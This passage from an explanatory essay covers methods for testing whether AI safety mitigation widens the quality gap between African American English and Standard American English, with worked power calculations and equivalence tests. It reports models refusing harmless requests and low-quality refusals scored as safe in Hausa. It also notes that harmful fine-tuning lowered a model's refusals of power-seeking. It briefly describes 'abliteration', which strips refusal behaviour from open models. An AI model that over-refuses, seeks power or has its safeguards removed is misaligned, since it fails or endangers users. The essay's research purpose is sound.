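A small added gap is a good result only if the mitigation also works on AAE. Yoon and colleagues found a similar problem across languages. They measured how much safety training degraded a model's answers by counting how often a judge preferred answers from a version without it. Safety training degraded Qwen3-32B's answers only slightly in several languages other than English, but it also protected users less in those languages. In most of the other cases, speakers of other languages got less protection than English speakers and a greater loss in answer quality.

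A fair test compares how much accuracy each dialect loses for an equal reduction in toxicity, even if that reduction takes different strengths of mitigation in the two dialects. Suppose mitigation halves toxicity in SAE but reduces it by only a quarter in AAE, and accuracy falls by 1 point in both. The added gap is zero. But if the developer strengthens the mitigation until toxicity has also halved in AAE, accuracy on AAE might fall by 4 points, compared with 1 point on SAE for the same reduction.

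The output may be more toxic in one dialect than in the other. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that two open models wrote more negative text after an instruction in AAE than after one in SAE, especially about politics and religion, though it tested only one AAE instruction.

### Changing the strength

Testing the mitigation at several strengths shows whether the added gap grows as the mitigation gets stronger. If it does, that is good evidence that the mitigation causes it. These tests can also reveal damage that appears only above a certain strength.

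Kaplan used this approach for a different problem, the effect of training a model on harmful advice. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with a different share of harmful answers each time. Kaplan then measured how often it turned down chances to gain resources or power for itself. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct answers:

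| Share of harmful answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A single test at 75% with reasoning on would have found almost nothing. Performance on AAE might not degrade in the same pattern, but reasoning could plausibly help a model understand a sentence it would otherwise misread. Developers should therefore test with reasoning both on and off, especially since many apps turn it off to save money.

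Comparing two runs of the same version also helps. Kaplan ran every version twice, and the two runs differed significantly on this measure in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Results for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both versions should run on the same server.

### Adding spelling errors to SAE

Mitigation might make a model worse at every kind of unusual text, including AAE. To test this, researchers can add errors to the SAE texts, much as *The Dialect Tax* did. Harvey and colleagues have published code that repeats, drops and swaps letters or replaces them with characters from neighboring keys.

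The number of errors matters. Ideally, the unmitigated model should do as badly on the misspelled SAE as it does on AAE, so that both start from the same level. Suppose it gets 76% right on each, and mitigation lowers its accuracy on AAE to 71%. There are two clear outcomes:

| Accuracy on misspelled SAE after mitigation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 71% | The model got worse at unusual text in general |
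| 75% | The problem is mostly specific to AAE |

Both problems leave AAE speakers worse off, but the remedies differ. Training on messier text might fix the first, while the second needs better toxicity labels or more AAE in the training data.

Random errors are an imperfect control because people who write "wit" for "with" do so consistently, so a model can learn the pattern. A second control could use SAE paraphrases, which change the wording without adding errors.

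### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a developer tests comprehension on 1,000 pairs of harmless texts and gets these invented results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SAE | 80% | 79% | −1 |
| Accuracy on AAE | 76% | 71% | −5 |
| Dialect gap | 4 points | 8 points | +4 |

The added gap is 4 points. To find out how precise this is, the developer calculates a difference, d, for each pair, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

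d = (AAE before − AAE after) − (SAE before − SAE after)

For example, d is 1 if mitigation turns a right answer on the AAE text into a wrong one and changes nothing on the SAE text. These outcomes would produce the accuracies above:

| What changed | Share of pairs | d |
|---|---|---|
| AAE answer went from right to wrong | 12% | 1 |
| SAE answer went from wrong to right | 8% | 1 |
| AAE answer went from wrong to right | 7% | −1 |
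| SAE answer went from right to wrong | 9% | −1 |
| Neither | 64% | 0 |

The average of d is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, or 4 points. Its standard deviation, which measures how much d varies from pair to pair, is about 0.6. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × 0.6 / √1,000 ≈ 0.037

The added gap is 4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 and barely excludes zero. With 300 pairs, the margin of error would be 6.8 points and the interval would run from −2.8 to 10.8, so the same added gap would not be statistically significant.

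Even 1,000 pairs are too few to detect this harm reliably, because another sample might happen to show a smaller gap. By convention, a test should have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect it looks for. That requires roughly

number of pairs = (2.8 × standard deviation / added gap)²

Here are the chances of detecting a true added gap of 4 points:

| Pairs | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the gap |
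|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±6.8 points | 21% |
| 1,000 | ±3.7 points | 56% |
| 1,770 | ±2.8 points | 80% |

Neither the 346 human-written pairs by Deas and colleagues nor ReDial's 1,216 would be enough for this test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, notes that chance can often explain a 2-point difference even on a few thousand questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question, as in this example, instead of comparing overall averages. If the developer treated the four accuracies as if they were from four unrelated sets of texts, the margin of error would grow to 5.2 points and the test would miss the harm even with 1,000 pairs.

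Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also helps, because models don't always give the same answer. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Rewording the same questions adds much less information than writing new ones. If the 1,000 pairs were 100 questions worded ten ways, and the model responded the same way to all ten wordings of each question, the developer would effectively have only 100 pairs and a margin of error of almost 12 points. Miller found that ignoring groups of related questions made the margin of error on one reading test a third of its correct size.

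### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

With 300 pairs, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" in how mitigation affected the two dialects. But the interval, −2.8 to 10.8 points, includes both zero and 10, so the test was too small to distinguish no added gap from one of 10 points. If finding no significant difference were enough to pass, the easiest way to pass would be to run a tiny test.

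To show that mitigation treats the dialects about equally, a developer has to choose the largest added gap it would tolerate and show that the true added gap is probably smaller. If the limit is 2 points, the usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that its upper end is below 2. The interval can be narrower than the usual 95% interval because only the upper end matters, and the true added gap will be above it only 5% of the time.

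This takes far more data than detecting a large harm. If the true added gap is zero and the standard deviation is still 0.6, the developer needs about 5,600 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. That is more than twice as many as in the Groenwold set. With fewer pairs, the result may be inconclusive.

The limit should depend on what happens when the model fails. An added gap of 2 percentage points means that, for every 1,000 messages in each dialect, mitigation causes 20 more failures in AAE than in SAE. This may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for questions about medication. AAE speakers should help choose the limit, since the extra failures affect them.

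The developer also has to choose the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team that finds an upper end of 3.9 points can decide afterward that 4 was acceptable. Kaplan compares some results with a limit of 5 points but acknowledges not having set it before measuring.

The developer should also set a limit on how much the reduction in toxicity can differ between dialects, because "no significant difference" doesn't show that toxicity fell equally in both. The developer should name one main measure and one mitigation strength in advance. Four measures at five strengths make 20 tests, and at the 5% significance level, on average one of them will look significant by chance even if mitigation treats the dialects identically.

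### When bad writing passes for safety

A model that can't write a useful answer can't write a useful harmful one either. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found an extreme case in Hausa, a language with over 200 million speakers in West Africa. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training it on safe answers, and then again after preference training with DPO:

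| Version | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Language quality of responses to harmful requests (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Trained on safe answers | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| Then trained with DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

All three versions score as perfectly safe on refusal rate alone, but the judge, Google's Gemini, rated 96.2% of the original model's refusals as low quality. The original model often didn't engage with the request at all. DPO made the model refuse fewer harmless requests but undid nearly all the improvement in its Hausa.

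Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". They had a language model judge whether each response was appropriate, so a garbled answer didn't automatically count as safe. In the African languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for safety and 8.4 for language quality. On English translations of the same requests, it scored 76.0 and 74.1. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model they tested this way, scored 96.7 and 86.2 in the African languages, so the problem is much smaller in better models.

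Models handle AAE far better than Llama handles these languages, so they are unlikely to answer an AAE speaker with gibberish. They are more likely to misinterpret the question and answer it fluently. If someone asks in AAE for a threatening message, the reply may be harmless only because the model misinterpreted the request.

For the toxic sets, raters should sort the answers into three groups: those that appropriately decline or redirect the request, those that comply with it, and those that misunderstand it. Counting the last group as safe would reward a method for making the model worse at AAE.

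### What outsiders can do without the earlier version

Outsiders can sometimes approximate the missing version of an open model. For their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues used copies of four open models with the refusal training largely removed. The technique, called "abliteration", uses no new training data. It finds the direction in a model's hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then changes the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction.

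Abliteration can also damage other abilities. Yoon and colleagues checked that it affected performance on ordinary tasks about equally across languages, and an AAE study would need the same check for dialects. They also compared the results with those from their two trained copies of Qwen3-8B. Both methods found the largest penalty in English. The penalty in Chinese was 16.4 points lower than in English with the trained copies and 1.8 points lower with abliteration, a discrepancy they attribute to heavy Chinese safety training in the released model. Abliteration may therefore correctly show which language has the larger penalty without reliably measuring the difference. They left AAE for future work.

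Abliteration also can't restore documents that a filter removed before pretraining. Outsiders could study the effect of filtering by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. This would measure the effect of the particular filter they used, but not how filtering changed a company's model.

Outsiders can only send messages to a closed chatbot and compare its answers. This can show that the service works worse for AAE, but not whether mitigation widened the gap.

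Outside auditors can learn more from a copy of the chatbot, such as the one made of Amazon's Rufus. Harvey and colleagues suggest changing one part of the copy at a time. For instance, running it with and without a moderation filter would measure the gap that the filter adds, though not the effect of safety training inside the model. But they warn against using a copy to judge anything that the real chatbot's safeguards would affect, unless the auditors can reproduce those safeguards.

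Comparing old and new releases is less informative because companies usually change many things at once. Still, outsiders who save their prompts and results now can tell whether a later release widened the gap, even if they can't tell why.

### What developers report

There is little evidence on how often developers run such tests. Abdullah and Orji write that they know of no deployment guidelines that require developers to check language models used in housing for dialect prejudice before release. But those checks would measure prejudice rather than utility, and developers might test for either without being required to, so we can't infer whether the major companies measure performance on AAE or publish the results.

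Readers can check whether a model's documentation reports results for AAE separately from other English, both before and after mitigation. Without all of these results, they can't tell how much mitigation added to the gap between the two, however good the model's overall safety score is. The documentation should also give the number of pairs and the margin of error. Otherwise, when a test finds no added gap, readers can't tell whether the model is fair or the test was too small to detect one.
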